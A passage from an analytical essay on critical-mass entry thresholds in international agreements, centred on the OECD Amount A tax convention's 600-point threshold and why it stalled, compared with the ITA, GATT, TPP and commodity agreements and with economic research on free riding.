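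Counting companies has practical advantages over weighting them by profit. Profits are more volatile than the number of companies. Between 2020 and 2021, the OECD's estimate of the covered groups' profit above the 10 per cent margin rose by 74 per cent, from 454 to 790 billion dollars, while the number of groups rose by 44 per cent. A count also requires governments to agree only on which companies qualify and where their parents are. Profit weights would have required them to agree on adjusted profit figures for every company as well, before the convention's own procedures for settling such questions existed.

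Profits would probably have been a better measure of how much Amount A can deliver. The 31 American groups average 1.7 billion euros of Amount A profit each, and the other 37 average 1.0 billion. But neither measure shows where relief would come from, since a group may book its profits outside the country where it has its headquarters.

### Withdrawal and the 550-point floor

A party can give notice to leave once the convention has been in force for five years. It remains bound at least until the first 1 January that falls twelve months or more after the notice.

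If a withdrawal leaves the remaining parties with fewer than 550 points, the convention ends for all of them on the day the withdrawal takes effect. If every listed country were a party, an American withdrawal would leave 513 points and end the convention. No other single withdrawal would end it, since even without China and Hong Kong the remaining parties would have 817 points.

If the convention had fewer parties, other countries could also end it by withdrawing. If its only parties were the United States, France, the United Kingdom and Belgium, which together hold 600 points, France's withdrawal would end it by leaving 544 points, but the United Kingdom's would not, because 551 would remain. Because the termination threshold is 50 points below the entry threshold, the convention does not end whenever a minor party leaves.

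The TPP had no such floor, and the cocoa agreement requires only a special session in this situation. Because the Amount A convention would terminate automatically if the United States left, a government that had given up a digital services tax could then reintroduce it. It might have to wait more than six years, because of the initial five-year period and the notice period.

### The seven-year review

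Seven years after the convention enters into force, the parties must review how well it works, including whether relief arrives on time and whether governments have removed their digital services taxes. If they judge the implementation successful, the revenue threshold falls from 20 billion euros to 10 billion, which brings in many more companies.

Under Article 43, implementation is presumed successful and the revenue limit falls unless enough parties object in writing within three months of the end of the review. An objection succeeds if it comes from a simple majority of the parties, or from at least twenty parties with 600 points or more. The parties then have about two years to fix the problems. Blocking the change a second time again takes a simple majority, or at least twenty-five parties with 700 points. If the second objection succeeds, the convention ends unless a simple majority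 votes within three months to keep it.

The weighted objection lets home countries resist when customers' countries outnumber them. If all 138 jurisdictions that approved the July 2023 outcome statement were separate parties, an objection would need either a simple majority of 70 or twenty parties with enough points. In a convention of thirty parties, the weighted route would make no difference, because sixteen objections are a majority and need no points. The weighted route requires fewer parties than a majority only if there are at least forty parties in the first round, or fifty in the second.

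On the Annex I points, no weighted objection could succeed without the United States, because the others together have only 513. The United States would also need nineteen other parties with 114 points among them in the first round, and twenty-four with 214 points in the second. China with Hong Kong would supply most of those 214 points but leave the objectors 32 short.

### Updating the points

Article 47 requires the parties to update the points for the review, again at least a year after they judge the implementation successful, and every five years after that. The updates should keep the points from going out of date, as the GATT's weights did. They would also account for the companies brought in by the lower revenue limit, so countries with many medium-sized multinationals would presumably gain points.

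But updates are subject to the general rule that the parties decide by consensus, so a country about to lose points could hold one up. The convention does not specify what happens then, but the old points would presumably stay in use, since the termination article refers to Annex I or the most recent update.

The wording is also unclear about updates after the first. The parties must use data on covered groups "residing in Parties", which could mean that companies based in outside countries no longer count in the total. That could determine whether the parties meet the 550-point floor. Suppose the United States and China with Hong Kong were the only parties with points. They have 668 points in the Annex I table, so a Chinese withdrawal would leave 486 and end the convention. If the update spread all 1,000 points among the parties, the United States would have about 728, and the convention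 would stay in force after China withdrew.

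## The Amount A tax convention: why it has not entered into force

Governments have never been able to sign the Amount A convention, so its 600-point threshold has not been tested. The text first needs the agreement of the Inclusive Framework, the group of more than 140 jurisdictions that negotiates tax rules under the OECD and G20. In June 2024, only one objection prevented that agreement. Even with that agreement, the United States would probably have kept the convention out of force, because it holds 486 of the 999 points and the other jurisdictions cannot reach 600 on their own.

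### The 2021 agreement and the conditional pause

In October 2021 more than 135 jurisdictions agreed on a two-part plan. Pillar One contained Amount A, and Pillar Two was a 15 per cent minimum tax on the profits of large multinationals. The governments planned to open the Amount A convention for signature in 2022 and apply it from 2023. They also promised not to introduce new digital services taxes before the end of 2023.

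By July 2023 the members still had no final text, and the pause was due to end in less than six months. In the OECD's *Outcome Statement on the Two-Pillar Solution* (2023), 138 of the 143 members at the time set a new timetable, with a signing ceremony by the end of the year and entry into force in 2025. They agreed to extend the pause through 2024 only if at least 30 jurisdictions, accounting for at least 60 per cent of the parent companies of covered groups, signed before the end of 2023. If the convention then made enough progress, they could extend the pause again, to the end of 2025.

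These are almost the same numbers as in the convention's entry-into-force clause, but signing a treaty is much easier than ratifying it. An American president, for example, can sign one without asking the Senate. The condition protected governments that wanted a digital services tax from waiting indefinitely, because they would give up another year of revenue only if the companies' home countries showed that they still intended to go ahead with the convention.

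The United States could prevent this threshold from being met too. All the other jurisdictions together accounted for only about 51 per cent of the parent companies, according to the points the OECD published that October.

The text was released on 11 October 2023. With its two companion documents it ran to almost 900 pages, and it was not yet open for signature, according to EY's *OECD releases Multilateral Convention to implement Pillar One Amount A* (2023). The US Treasury asked for public comments by 11 December, less than three weeks before the signing deadline. Five days after the release, Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen said that the United States would not be ready to sign that year (Politico's *Yellen says US is not ready to sign global tax treaty* (2023)). No jurisdiction had signed by the end of the year, so neither the 30-jurisdiction nor the 60 per cent condition was met, and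 the extension of the pause never took effect.

This failure seems to have done little damage. Canada introduced a digital services tax in June 2024, but it had never promised to wait another year, because it was one of the five members that had not approved the July statement. The pause also applied only to new taxes, so France, Italy, Spain, the United Kingdom and others could keep their existing ones until the convention took effect.

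### Objections from Brazil, Colombia and India

Footnotes in the published text record disagreements. BDO's *OECD Releases Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* names Brazil, Colombia and India as the countries that objected to some of the convention's provisions.

One of the main disputes was probably over withholding taxes, which a country charges on payments to foreign companies, such as royalties. Under the 2023 text, a country that collects these taxes from a group receives less Amount A profit, on the reasoning that it already taxes some of the group's profits. Developing countries often rely on withholding taxes because they are easy to collect.

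The effect can be large. In the earlier example, a country with a profitable local subsidiary could collect 16.5 million euros in Amount A tax. Suppose it also collects 5 million in withholding taxes from the group. At a tax rate of 25 per cent, that equals the tax on 20 million of profit. Under the formula that EY describes, the country would count 85 per cent of this, or 17 million, as excess profit it already taxes, and would subtract 90 per cent of the 17 million from its Amount A profit. Its Amount A tax would fall to about 12.7 million, so it would lose 3.8 million because it had collected 5 million in another way. (The convention suspends this adjustment for the first two years.)

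Negotiators settled the footnoted disputes in the first half of 2024, according to the OECD's *Pillar One Update from the Co-Chairs of the Inclusive Framework on BEPS*. They softened the withholding rule for lower-income countries and clarified the definition of a digital services tax. They also added an option to apply the convention jointly to a state and a territory whose foreign relations that state handles.

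India has 15 points under the convention and Brazil and Colombia have none, so none of the three objectors could have kept it from entering into force by refusing to ratify. They had influence because the Inclusive Framework works by consensus, and they used that influence to get changes before there was a text to ratify.

### The dispute over Amount B

Pillar One's second component, Amount B, deals with the older problem of how to price goods that a multinational's local subsidiary buys from its parent and resells. That price determines the subsidiary's profit and local tax. Tax authorities are supposed to use the price that unrelated companies would have agreed, but this is often hard to establish. If a subsidiary pays its parent 95 for goods it sells at 100, the local authority may argue that 85 would have been a fair price and that the subsidiary's profit before other costs should have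 been 15 instead of 5.

Amount B would replace that argument with a standard profit margin for subsidiaries that do only basic marketing and distribution. The OECD expected it to deal with 30 to 70 per cent of current disputes of this kind in some of the poorer countries it was meant to help.

In February 2024 members made Amount B optional, but the United States wanted it to be mandatory for countries that joined the convention. Members had already promised in July 2023 to consider the "interdependence" of Amount B and the convention's signing and entry into force. For the United States, linking the two made sense as part of a bargain in which it would give other countries more rights to tax American companies, and in return those companies would have fewer disputes with foreign tax authorities.

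The negotiators missed the 31 March 2024 deadline for more guidance on Amount B, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Divisions Persist Over Global Tax Deal’s Transfer Pricing Rules* (2024). In May, Yellen said that the United States would not sign the convention until India and China settled the remaining questions. EY's *Report on recent US international tax developments* (2024) quotes her calling India "a holdout" and saying that China had hardly engaged. Italy's finance minister, Giancarlo Giorgetti, expected the talks to fail and held the United States responsible, along with India and China (Malay Mail, 2024).

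By July Yellen had also named Australia as a holdout but thought China might still sign, according to headlines in Newsquawk's *US Treasury's Yellen said opposes shifting global tax agreement negotiations to UN* (2024). Most of what we know about these countries' positions comes from Yellen, who represented the other side of the dispute. The OECD's account is more neutral but does not name the countries. It lists four unresolved issues. The hardest was that some members thought the standard margins gave the wrong result for distributors in their countries. One proposed compromise would have let those members apply Amount B only to distributors with revenue below a set limit.

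### One objection in June 2024

The co-chairs asked members to adopt the revised convention in June 2024. Adoption fixes a treaty's wording, and the co-chairs told members that it would not oblige anyone to sign. One member objected on the grounds that members had not agreed on Amount B and that another member had accepted the text while reserving its position on signing.

The OECD has not named either member. One reason to suspect the United States is that the objection matches its position on Amount B. Another is that the Inclusive Framework went ahead with its Outcome Statement in July 2023 although five members did not approve it, so a single objection eleven months later would probably not have stopped the convention unless it came from a country the others needed.

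The objector's second reason was that it did not want to settle the text while another country might stay outside. A coverage threshold normally deals with this worry at the ratification stage, but the convention's points protect only against the absence of countries that are home to large multinationals. If that country was India, for example, the convention could have entered into force without it.

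### The Senate and the American withdrawal

Even a signed convention would have faced a difficult vote in the US Senate. The Constitution requires two thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, which means 67 if all 100 vote. In 2023 and 2024 the Democrats and their allies had 51 seats, so they would have needed at least 16 Republican votes.

International Tax Review's *OECD extends pillar one timeline in outcome statement* (2023) warned that Republicans in Congress could block the reforms even if Joe Biden won re-election. In March 2024 Mike Crapo, the senior Republican on the Senate's tax-writing committee, said the administration should have "deep reservations" about signing. He argued that the deal would reduce American revenue and not stop discriminatory taxes on American companies (EY (2024)).

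On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump declared that his predecessor's commitments under the tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress enacted them. This was simpler than withdrawing from the TPP because the United States had not signed the Amount A convention, so it did not have to notify a depositary that it was renouncing its signature.

In April 2025, at their first plenary meeting after Trump's order, the other members still described the Pillar One negotiations as ongoing (EY (2025)). But Amount A made no progress that year, according to the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal (2026), and some governments turned to other measures, including digital services taxes.

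### Was the threshold to blame?

The convention has to pass through several stages, each with its own rule, and it has stopped at the first.

| Stage | Rule | Who can stop it alone | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the text | Consensus of the Inclusive Framework | In principle, any member | One member objected in June 2024 |
| Signature | Each government decides for itself | Nobody | The convention never opened for signature |
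| Ratification | 30 states with 600 points | United States | Not reached |
| Decision to start | Majority of ratifying states, with 600 points | United States, and perhaps others | Not reached |

The immediate cause was therefore the failure to reach consensus, and the 600-point threshold has not yet blocked the convention. But if the members had adopted the text in June 2024 and Biden had signed it that summer, the convention would still have needed 67 votes in the US Senate, and a president who rejected the deal took office in January 2025. The other countries cannot reach 600 points without the United States, so the threshold would almost certainly have stopped the convention by now if the dispute over Amount B had not stopped it first.

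Even if the negotiators had left out the threshold, few governments would have wanted the convention without the United States. The American absence would have sharply reduced most participants' revenue, and they would still have had to repeal their digital taxes and risk American retaliation. Parrinello and colleagues estimate, however, that France and Austria would still have gained.

The United States thus has a veto mostly because of where the companies are based, and the points make that veto legally binding. The points may also have strengthened the American negotiating position on Amount B, because other governments knew that the convention could not enter into force if they conceded nothing. The published record does not show how much this mattered.

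### Tariff threats and digital services taxes

Under the convention, countries were supposed to remove their digital services taxes in exchange for the right to tax a share of multinationals' profits. The United States has instead threatened tariffs to get the taxes removed without giving anything up.

Canada is the clearest success of US trade pressure against digital services taxes. After Canada introduced its tax, the Biden administration objected but urged countries to finish Pillar One, which an American trade official called "the best path" for dealing with the problem (Asia Financial). Trump instead broke off trade talks with Canada over the tax in June 2025. Two days later, just before companies were due to make their first payments, Canada announced that it would repeal the tax.

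India's reasons are less clear. It abolished its two levies on foreign digital businesses, one from August 2024 and the other from April 2025. The second decision came amid American tariff threats, but the first came before Trump's election.

The United Kingdom still had its 2 per cent digital services tax in June 2026 (Ingham, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that tax US tech giants*). That month Trump threatened an immediate 100 per cent tariff on the exports of any country that taxed American digital services (CBS News, *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*). The threat came a day after the EU ratified a trade deal with the United States, and the European Commission did not back down (Stan, 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*).

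The tariff threat is out of proportion to the revenue, since even the British tax raised only about 416 million euros a year in Parrinello and colleagues' comparison with Amount A. This gives governments a strong reason to back down if they believe the threat, but it also makes the threat less credible, because American importers would pay the tariff on everything they buy from the country.

Each tax that a government repeals under pressure also weakens the case in Washington for the convention, because the United States gets the benefit it wanted from Amount A and keeps its existing rights to tax its companies. But if the EU and the United Kingdom keep their taxes, the United States would still gain something from an agreement that permanently removes those taxes.

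### Talks resume in 2026

Governments returned to the subject in 2026, after settling a separate dispute over the minimum tax. According to an OECD report in April, leading members of the Inclusive Framework wanted to resume discussions, partly to keep harmful national measures from spreading (EY (2026)). The OECD's staff would first review the work so far and collect views on what had gone wrong.

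In May the G7 finance ministers, including the American one, asked the OECD for a progress report by the end of the year. They hoped to reach a "shared understanding of challenges posed to the international tax system" by then (Bloomberg Tax's *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End*, 2026). In late October the OECD announced that the members had asked it to plan how to continue the work (Law360's *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*).

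These aims are modest compared with June 2024, when governments had a complete treaty and one objector. They are now trying to agree on what the problem is, and the G7's request does not commit them to Amount A or its 600-point threshold.

### The minimum tax: national laws instead of a treaty

Pillar Two's minimum tax has gone much further than Amount A. By January 2025, 55 jurisdictions had passed or introduced laws for it, and ten more had taken concrete steps (OECD (2025)). Governments could do this without a treaty or a critical-mass threshold because each applies the tax through its own law.

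If a group pays less than 15 per cent on its profits in some country, other governments can charge a top-up tax to make up the difference. Suppose an American group earns 100 million euros in a country that taxes it at 5 per cent. Leaving aside a deduction for payroll and equipment, the top-up is 10 million. That country can collect the top-up itself. If it doesn't, the parent company's home country can collect it under the income inclusion rule. If the home country hasn't adopted that rule, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group has subsidiaries, such as France or Japan, divide the 10 million among themselves.

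A country therefore can't protect its companies by staying out. Other countries would collect the revenue instead, which gives it a reason to join. Under Amount A, by contrast, a home country's absence reduces what every other country can tax.

The minimum tax also met opposition in Washington because of its undertaxed profits rule. In the first half of 2025 Congress considered a retaliatory tax on investors from countries that applied the rule to American companies. It dropped the proposal after the G7 agreed in June to exempt groups with American parents from both that rule and the income inclusion rule (RegFollower, a tax news site).

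On 5 January 2026 the Inclusive Framework, which by then had 147 members, turned this into a general arrangement. It created two safe harbours for groups whose home country has a tax system the members recognise as eligible (RegFollower). The main one, written with the United States in mind, exempts a group from both rules. American groups must still pay any top-up tax that a country charges on profits earned within its borders. In the example, the low-tax country could still collect the 10 million, but if it chose not to, France and Japan could no longer collect it.

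Critics say that the exemption favours powerful multinationals and will cost other governments billions. The United States had no formal power to stop the minimum tax from taking effect in France or Japan, but it obtained an exemption by threatening retaliation. The tax remains in force, and governments can still apply it to most groups based outside the United States and to profits that American groups earn on their territory, whereas they have collected nothing from Amount A.

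Another Pillar Two rule uses a treaty that does not depend on broad coverage. The rule lets a developing country tax some payments within a multinational, such as interest and royalties, if the receiving country taxes them at less than 9 per cent. Any two countries with a tax treaty can also adopt the rule between themselves. In September 2024, when the Amount A convention still had no final text, 19 members signed the Pillar Two treaty or a letter promising to do so.

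### The United Nations convention

Many developing countries have turned to the United Nations, where they have a majority. Negotiators there are working on a framework convention on tax and two protocols, one of which covers cross-border services, including digital ones. Their sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November 2026. They plan three more sessions in 2027 and intend to submit the texts to the General Assembly that September (Bajpai, 2026, in *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*).

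Only eight countries voted against the terms of reference for these talks: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States has since said it will reject the outcome. It objects to the move away from consensus. Yellen had already made that objection in July 2024, when the need for consensus was holding up the convention the United States preferred.

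These countries' power over the result will depend on the entry clause. If it requires only a set number of ratifications, as most treaties do, the eight will not be able to stop the convention. Under the Amount A weights they could easily stop it, because together they have 599 of the 999 points and all other countries combined would have only 400.

Even if a UN convention enters into force, it could do little to change how participants tax companies from countries that stay out. If Nigeria has a tax treaty with the United Kingdom that limits how it can tax British firms, a UN convention that the United Kingdom has not joined cannot change those limits. Some governments want the convention to require participants to renegotiate their existing tax treaties to match it (Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*). That would help between participants, but a participant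 could only ask an outside country for new terms, or cancel their treaty and risk companies being taxed twice.

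## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the main cases. It omits the minimum numbers of states that the timber, cocoa, TPP and Amount A clauses also require. The telecommunications and finance protocols had no percentage threshold and are included for comparison.

| Agreement | Quantity measured | Threshold | Reference data | Who certifies | One party can block with | Fallback | Rule after entry | Outcome |
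|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GATT (1947) | Signatories' external trade | 85% | Shares fixed in an annex | Depositary | More than 15% | None in the clause; separate provisional protocol | None on coverage | Never met; applied provisionally |
| ITA (1996) | World trade in the products | About 90% | Most recent available | Participants, using WTO Secretariat figures | More than about 10% | Could proceed if "somewhat short" | None; tariff cuts stay binding | Met at 92.5% in 1997 |
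| Telecoms and finance protocols (1997) | Members with schedules attached | All | None needed | Members that had accepted | Any one member | Those that had accepted could decide | None on coverage | In force through the fallback, 1998 and 1999 |
| Timber (2006) | Producers' votes; consumers' share of world imports | 60% of each | Votes in an annex; 2005 imports | Depositary | More than 40% of either | Lower shares, then a meeting | Fixed term, extendable | Met in 2011, almost four years late |
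| Cocoa (2010) | Exports; imports | 80%; 60% | Three-season averages in annexes | Depositary | More than 20% of exports or 40% of imports | Provisional entry, then a meeting with no minimum share | Special session if a departure takes shares below the threshold | Missed; provisionally in force since 2012 |
| ITA expansion (2015) | World trade in the products | About 90% | Most recent available | Participants, using WTO Secretariat figures | More than about 10% | None | None; tariff cuts stay binding | Met at about 90% |
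| Environmental goods (drafts) | World trade in the products | 80% or 90% | Not settled | Not settled | More than 20% or 10% | Not settled | China proposed a snapback below 70% | Talks collapsed in 2016 |
| TPP (2016) | Signatories' GDP | 85% | IMF figures for 2013 | Depositary | More than 15% | None | None; others stay bound if one leaves | Not met; replaced by the CPTPP |
| Amount A (2023) | Parent companies, as points | 600 of 999 points | Points fixed in an annex | Depositary, then a vote of ratifying states | 400 points | None | Ends if parties fall below 550 points | Never opened for signature |

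The height of a threshold poorly predicts whether governments will meet it. They twice met a threshold of about 90 per cent, while Amount A's 60 per cent cannot be met while the United States stays out. How the weight is divided, and whether a party large enough to block still has doubts, matters more. The three parties that could have blocked the ITA had written it, and no single producer could block the timber agreement. The GATT and the TPP each depended on a country that never ratified. Cocoa importers, however, missed their threshold even though the EU, the only importer large enough to block, had joined.

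Governments that wanted to go ahead after missing a threshold usually found a way. They used a provisional protocol for the GATT, a meeting for cocoa, a vote among those willing to proceed for telecommunications and finance, and a new treaty for the TPP. They have not found a way for Amount A so far, because most of what the other countries would gain depends on the United States, which has not joined.

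The negotiators who considered a 90 per cent threshold were all working on open tariff agreements, which also benefit outsiders. These agreements had the greatest need for a rule that continues to apply after entry into force, because an outsider's exports can grow for decades under a zero tariff. Only China's proposal for environmental goods would have provided such a rule.

### How high does a threshold have to be?

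For an open tariff agreement, the critical-mass threshold depends on how much free riding the participants can tolerate. Economists have studied free riding much more than the threshold. Ludema and Mayda (2009), in *Do countries free ride on MFN?*, modelled a country that imports a product from several exporters and will lower its tariff if they offer something in return. Each exporter can join the bargain or stay out, and gets the lower tariff either way.

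Leaving aside pressure from producers at home, the tariff that the importer and the participating exporters agree on is

*t* = (1 − Θ) / ξ

where Θ is the participating exporters' share of the importer's market, and ξ measures how strongly exporters' supply responds to price. If ξ is 5, the importer charges 20 per cent when it bargains with nobody. It charges 4 per cent when exporters with 80 per cent of its market take part, 2 per cent when they have 90 per cent, and nothing when all of them take part. Each extra percentage point of participation lowers the tariff by the same 0.2 points, so nothing special happens at 90 per cent or anywhere else.

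This formula uses a share of one country's imports, but negotiators use shares of world trade, which can hide large differences in how much outsiders sell to the participants.

Whether an exporter takes part depends roughly on the square of its market share. An exporter with 40 per cent of the market gains four times as much from any given tariff cut as one with 10 per cent, and its participation also makes the cut about four times as large. It should therefore be willing to offer about sixteen times as much. The sum of the exporters' squared shares is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that ranges from close to 0 with many small exporters to 1 with a single exporter. The model predicts lower tariffs where the index is higher.

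Ludema and Mayda tested this on American tariffs in 75 manufacturing industries, comparing the concentration of exporters in 1993, near the end of the Uruguay Round, with average tariffs from 1995 to 1999. A 0.1 rise in the concentration index was associated with a tariff 0.8 percentage points lower, about a fifth of the average tariff of 4.2 per cent. In a separate, more detailed dataset of 386 industries, the effect was about half as large but still clear.

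An alternative explanation is that American politics affected both the tariffs and the pattern of imports. To guard against this, the concentration of exporters to Canada was used to predict the American figure. The estimate barely changed but became less precise.

They also calculated that every exporter would take part once the index reached about 0.42. A market where one exporter has 60 per cent and another 25 would be that concentrated. If all the industries had been, American tariffs would have been about a third lower. (The 0.42 describes how exporters divide a market, so it is not a coverage threshold of 42 per cent.)

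In a second paper, *Do terms-of-trade effects matter for trade agreements?* (2011), Ludema and Mayda extended the test to more than 30 WTO members. They estimated that negotiation had made the average tariff about 20 per cent lower than if each country had set its own. That was between 63 and 80 per cent of the reduction available through bargaining, and free riding had prevented the rest. With full participation, tariffs would have been roughly 25 to 32 per cent below the level countries would have set on their own.

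Neither paper tests a coverage threshold, and the 2009 model rules them out by assumption. A threshold is a threat to keep the tariff high if someone stays out, and participants in that model cannot make this threat because they always choose the tariff that suits them best. The 2009 paper also describes an older model by Ludema in which talks break down for a time if one country free rides, so none does. Which model fits depends on whether governments with 85 per cent of a market would walk away from a deal that required 90.

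### A model with four equal countries

*The Free Rider Effect and Market Power in Trade Agreements* (Wong 2023), a theoretical paper from the research network CESifo, helps to show why that threat is hard to believe. Its model uses no trade data and has four countries, each of which imports one product from the other three. Countries that join an agreement set the tariffs that are best for them as a group and must charge outsiders the same rates.

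In an earlier model with three equal countries, all of them join. With four, three join and one stays out. If *e* is the amount of each export product that a country has, the outsider keeps its own tariff at *e*/5 while the participants lower theirs to *e*/13, so it has almost open access to their markets without joining. With three countries, an outsider would face a tariff of *e*/7, which is high enough to make joining worthwhile.

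In the model, if four equal countries each gain 100 when all of them join, an agreement among only three gives each participant 41 and the outsider 133. The temptation to stay out when the other three join is therefore worth 33.

A clause requiring all four to join would change the outsider's choice, because the outsider would get 100 by joining and nothing by refusing. But if it refuses anyway, the other three can still get 41 each by ignoring the clause, and an outsider that expects this will stay out. The threshold works only if participants will enforce it against their immediate interests, perhaps because they expect to negotiate similar agreements again.

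Real countries differ in size, and Wong finds that a large importer is more likely to stay out. This is partly because it also has more to lose by giving up its tariff.

### Two studies from 2026

The only estimate of a critical mass from actual trade is in *Tariff Cuts, Policy Uncertainty, and the Force of Many* (Chochua and Iodice, 2026), a working paper from ISET, an economics school at Tbilisi State University in Georgia. It uses data from 2012 to 2019 to study the ITA expansion, covering the 50 participants (counting EU members separately) and 176 other countries and territories. It compares the products in that expansion with 151 similar products that industry groups have proposed for a further one.

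Chochua and Iodice used a gravity model, which explains trade between two countries by their size and by the cost of trading with each other relative to all the alternatives. They first estimated how open each importer was to each product in each year, then separated the effects of three changes. Lower tariffs raised market access by about 1.3 per cent, and lower limits on future tariffs raised it by 1.1 per cent. Being in the agreement added a further 2 per cent, which they attribute to countries acting together. When several large markets open at once, exporters' access improves across the world, and this strengthens the effect of each country's own cut.

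To test whether the size of the group mattered, the study used differences in how governments classified the same products for customs. Ten of the products had no shared customs code, so each government had to choose one. The United States classed polishing pads for semiconductor wafers as machine parts, while the EU and China classed them as textile articles. The number of countries that freed trade under a given code therefore ranged from one to 50, for reasons that had little to do with trade policy.

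Their preferred estimate of the joint effect on market access is

−0.129 + 0.254 × ln(1 + *S*)

where *S* is the participants' share of world imports of the product, leaving out the importer in question. The expression is zero when *S* is about 0.66. It implies a gain of about 2 per cent at a share of 80 per cent, 3.4 per cent at 90 and 4.7 per cent at 100. As in Ludema and Mayda's formula, wider coverage is better throughout and there is no jump at 90.

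The 66 per cent figure is imprecise, because the standard errors of the two coefficients are around 30 per cent of their size, and a simpler version of the equation gives 61 per cent. Chochua and Iodice also assume that the product list did not reflect any government's narrow interests, although China had kept products off it for two years. They describe the timetable for tariff cuts as nearly uniform, with longer periods only for Albania, Malaysia and the Philippines. According to the CSIS study of the environmental talks, however, China took seven years to cut tariffs on 40 per cent of the products. If CSIS is right, the comparison between products is less reliable than Chochua and Iodice assume.

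Even if the estimate is accurate, it shows only when acting together adds to trade. A government deciding whether to join also wants to know how much outsiders will gain at its expense, which the study does not measure.

The other ISET paper, *Plurilateral Trade Agreements* (Chochua, Lake and Willmann, 2026), is a theoretical study of whether open plurilaterals would undermine preferential deals, in which a few countries lower tariffs only for one another. In its model, three governments anticipate each other's responses several moves ahead. They usually keep their preferential deals and add a plurilateral in one sector.

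The paper is more optimistic than Wong's about free riders. A small country that refuses to join a preferential deal between two large ones still joins the plurilateral agreement, because it gains from tariff cuts in one sector without opening the rest of its market. But in Wong's work, free riding among equals appeared only when a fourth country entered the model, so the paper's optimism may depend partly on there being only three countries.

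None of this research supports 90 per cent in particular. Ludema and Mayda's work and Wong's both suggest that free riding is a serious problem, but neither gives a coverage level at which it stops being one. Chochua and Iodice's figure is well below 90, and they note that even the usual benchmark of 80 per cent has no economic basis. The ITA's 90 per cent came from what the EU would accept in 1996, and later negotiators copied it.

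A government choosing a critical-mass threshold would do better to start from the particular market, looking at how much of the participants' imports comes from likely outsiders and how high the tariffs are. It can let a fifth of its imports in from outsiders duty-free if the tariff is 2 per cent and the goods are components that its factories need, but even a tenth may be too much if the tariff is 30 per cent and protects a large industry.

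Negotiators setting a threshold should also consider who would gain a veto. At 66 per cent, only a party with more than 34 per cent of the trade covered could block an agreement alone, and nobody in the 1996 talks had nearly that much. But a threshold that low would have put no pressure on anyone outside the Singapore group to join.

### Trade, GDP or companies

A good measure gives more weight to countries whose absence would do more harm to the others, and trade does this fairly well for a tariff agreement. An exporter that stays out free-rides on the others' tariff cuts, while an absent importer keeps its market closed to them. Adding exports and imports together treats these different harms as the same. In the environmental negotiations, the choice of whether to count imports would also decide whether India had a veto.

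Trade shares are also the easiest to dispute, because product lists rarely match customs codes and the choice of which trade flows to count can change the total by several percentage points. Participants in the ITA expansion reportedly had about 90 per cent of world trade in the products, but Chochua and Iodice put the participants' share of world imports at 82.6 per cent in 2015, which would have been below the agreement's threshold.

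These shares can go out of date quickly. China was a minor participant by its 1996 share, but its exports of the original ITA products rose fiftyfold between 1996 and 2013, and it became the world's largest exporter of electronics.

GDP is harder to dispute because governments can look it up in a published source and don't have to decide which products count as semiconductors. But it is only loosely related to harm because it doesn't reflect which markets are already open to whom.

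GDP shares calculated in dollars also change with exchange rates. Japan had 17.7 per cent of the TPP signatories' GDP on the World Bank's 2013 figures, and 16.4 per cent on the IMF's figures for 2014, when the yen was weaker. Another fall of that size in its share would have left Japan barely above the 15 per cent it needed for a veto. The negotiators removed that risk by naming 2013 in the clause.

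The number of parent companies is the most specialised measure of the three. It identifies the governments that most want digital services taxes removed and whose treaties could obstruct the new tax, but not the low-tax countries that would have to give up much of the revenue. The number can also change quickly, so the Amount A negotiators provided for updates to the points.

All three are substitutes for something negotiators would rather measure directly, such as the revenue or sales each government would lose if a given country stayed out. Those figures would require a forecast for every pair of countries, and every government would have a reason to contest them. A rough public statistic may be better if it gives the most important countries about the right weight.

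### Approximate wording and fixed points

The ITA participants had to judge for themselves whether they had "approximately 90 per cent", while the Amount A convention gives each country a fixed number of points and requires at least 600. The United States, France and the United Kingdom have 591 points together, so they need Belgium's points as well, though they could probably have met a requirement of "approximately 600" without them.

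Approximate wording suits a threshold when the participants decide together, soon after the negotiation, whether it has been met. When the participants in the Information Technology Agreement met in March 1997 to make that decision, they had recent figures and knew who else had joined.

Wording such as "approximately" would work badly for a treaty that countries ratify one at a time over several years. If Spain's legislature gives up a tax, it needs to know exactly when the obligation will start, and it would not want the date to depend on how other governments later interpret the word. Fixed points avoid this problem because the depositary only has to add them up.

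The wording also affects how undecided countries behave. Suppose participants have 87 per cent and one undecided country has 5. If the clause requires at least 90, that country may be able to demand a concession, because the agreement could fail without it. If the clause says "approximately 90", the others may go ahead anyway, which weakens the country's bargaining position but also makes it safer to stay out and free ride. Malaysia was in nearly this position in 1997, but it had reasons of its own to join.

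Fixed figures become outdated if nobody revises them, as happened with the GATT's annex.

The cocoa agreement combines the two methods. It sets fixed percentages that anyone can check, and if they aren't met, a meeting can decide that the shortfall is acceptable. This gives early ratifiers a clear rule but still lets the agreement enter into force after a small shortfall. The weakness is that the meeting can accept a shortfall of any size. Negotiators could set a lower limit, for instance by requiring 90 per cent for automatic entry into force and at least 75 per cent for a meeting to approve it.

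### The debate over critical mass as a method

Support for negotiating by critical mass grew as the Doha Round, the WTO's attempt at a broad agreement among all members, ran into trouble. In *Viability of a Critical Mass Framework for Agricultural Trade Negotiations*, Gallagher and Stoler (2010) proposed it as a better way to negotiate on agriculture. They pointed out that governments were supposed to settle the framework for the farm talks in 2003, but at the end of 2009 had 123 pages of drafts and no agreement.

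Low made a wider case for critical mass, arguing that the consensus rule favours the lowest common denominator and that governments unable to make progress at the WTO turn to regional deals instead. Critical mass would let some members take on more obligations than others while keeping all of them under one set of institutions.

The ITA expansion later became supporters' best example. Winslett called it the WTO's most successful attempt at freeing trade since 1995 and a template for other negotiations. The template did not work for environmental goods, so the conditions it describes may help an agreement without being enough to produce one.

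One criticism is that critical mass lets large economies set the agenda. The ITA offers some support for this, since the Quad largely settled the product list. Small countries could join or stay out but had little influence over the content.

Supporters can reply that large economies dominate ordinary trade rounds too. Under a long-standing GATT convention, a country negotiates each tariff with the product's main suppliers, and Ludema and Mayda found that this is close to the best available response to free riding. In an open agreement, small outsiders also get the tariff cuts without giving anything up.

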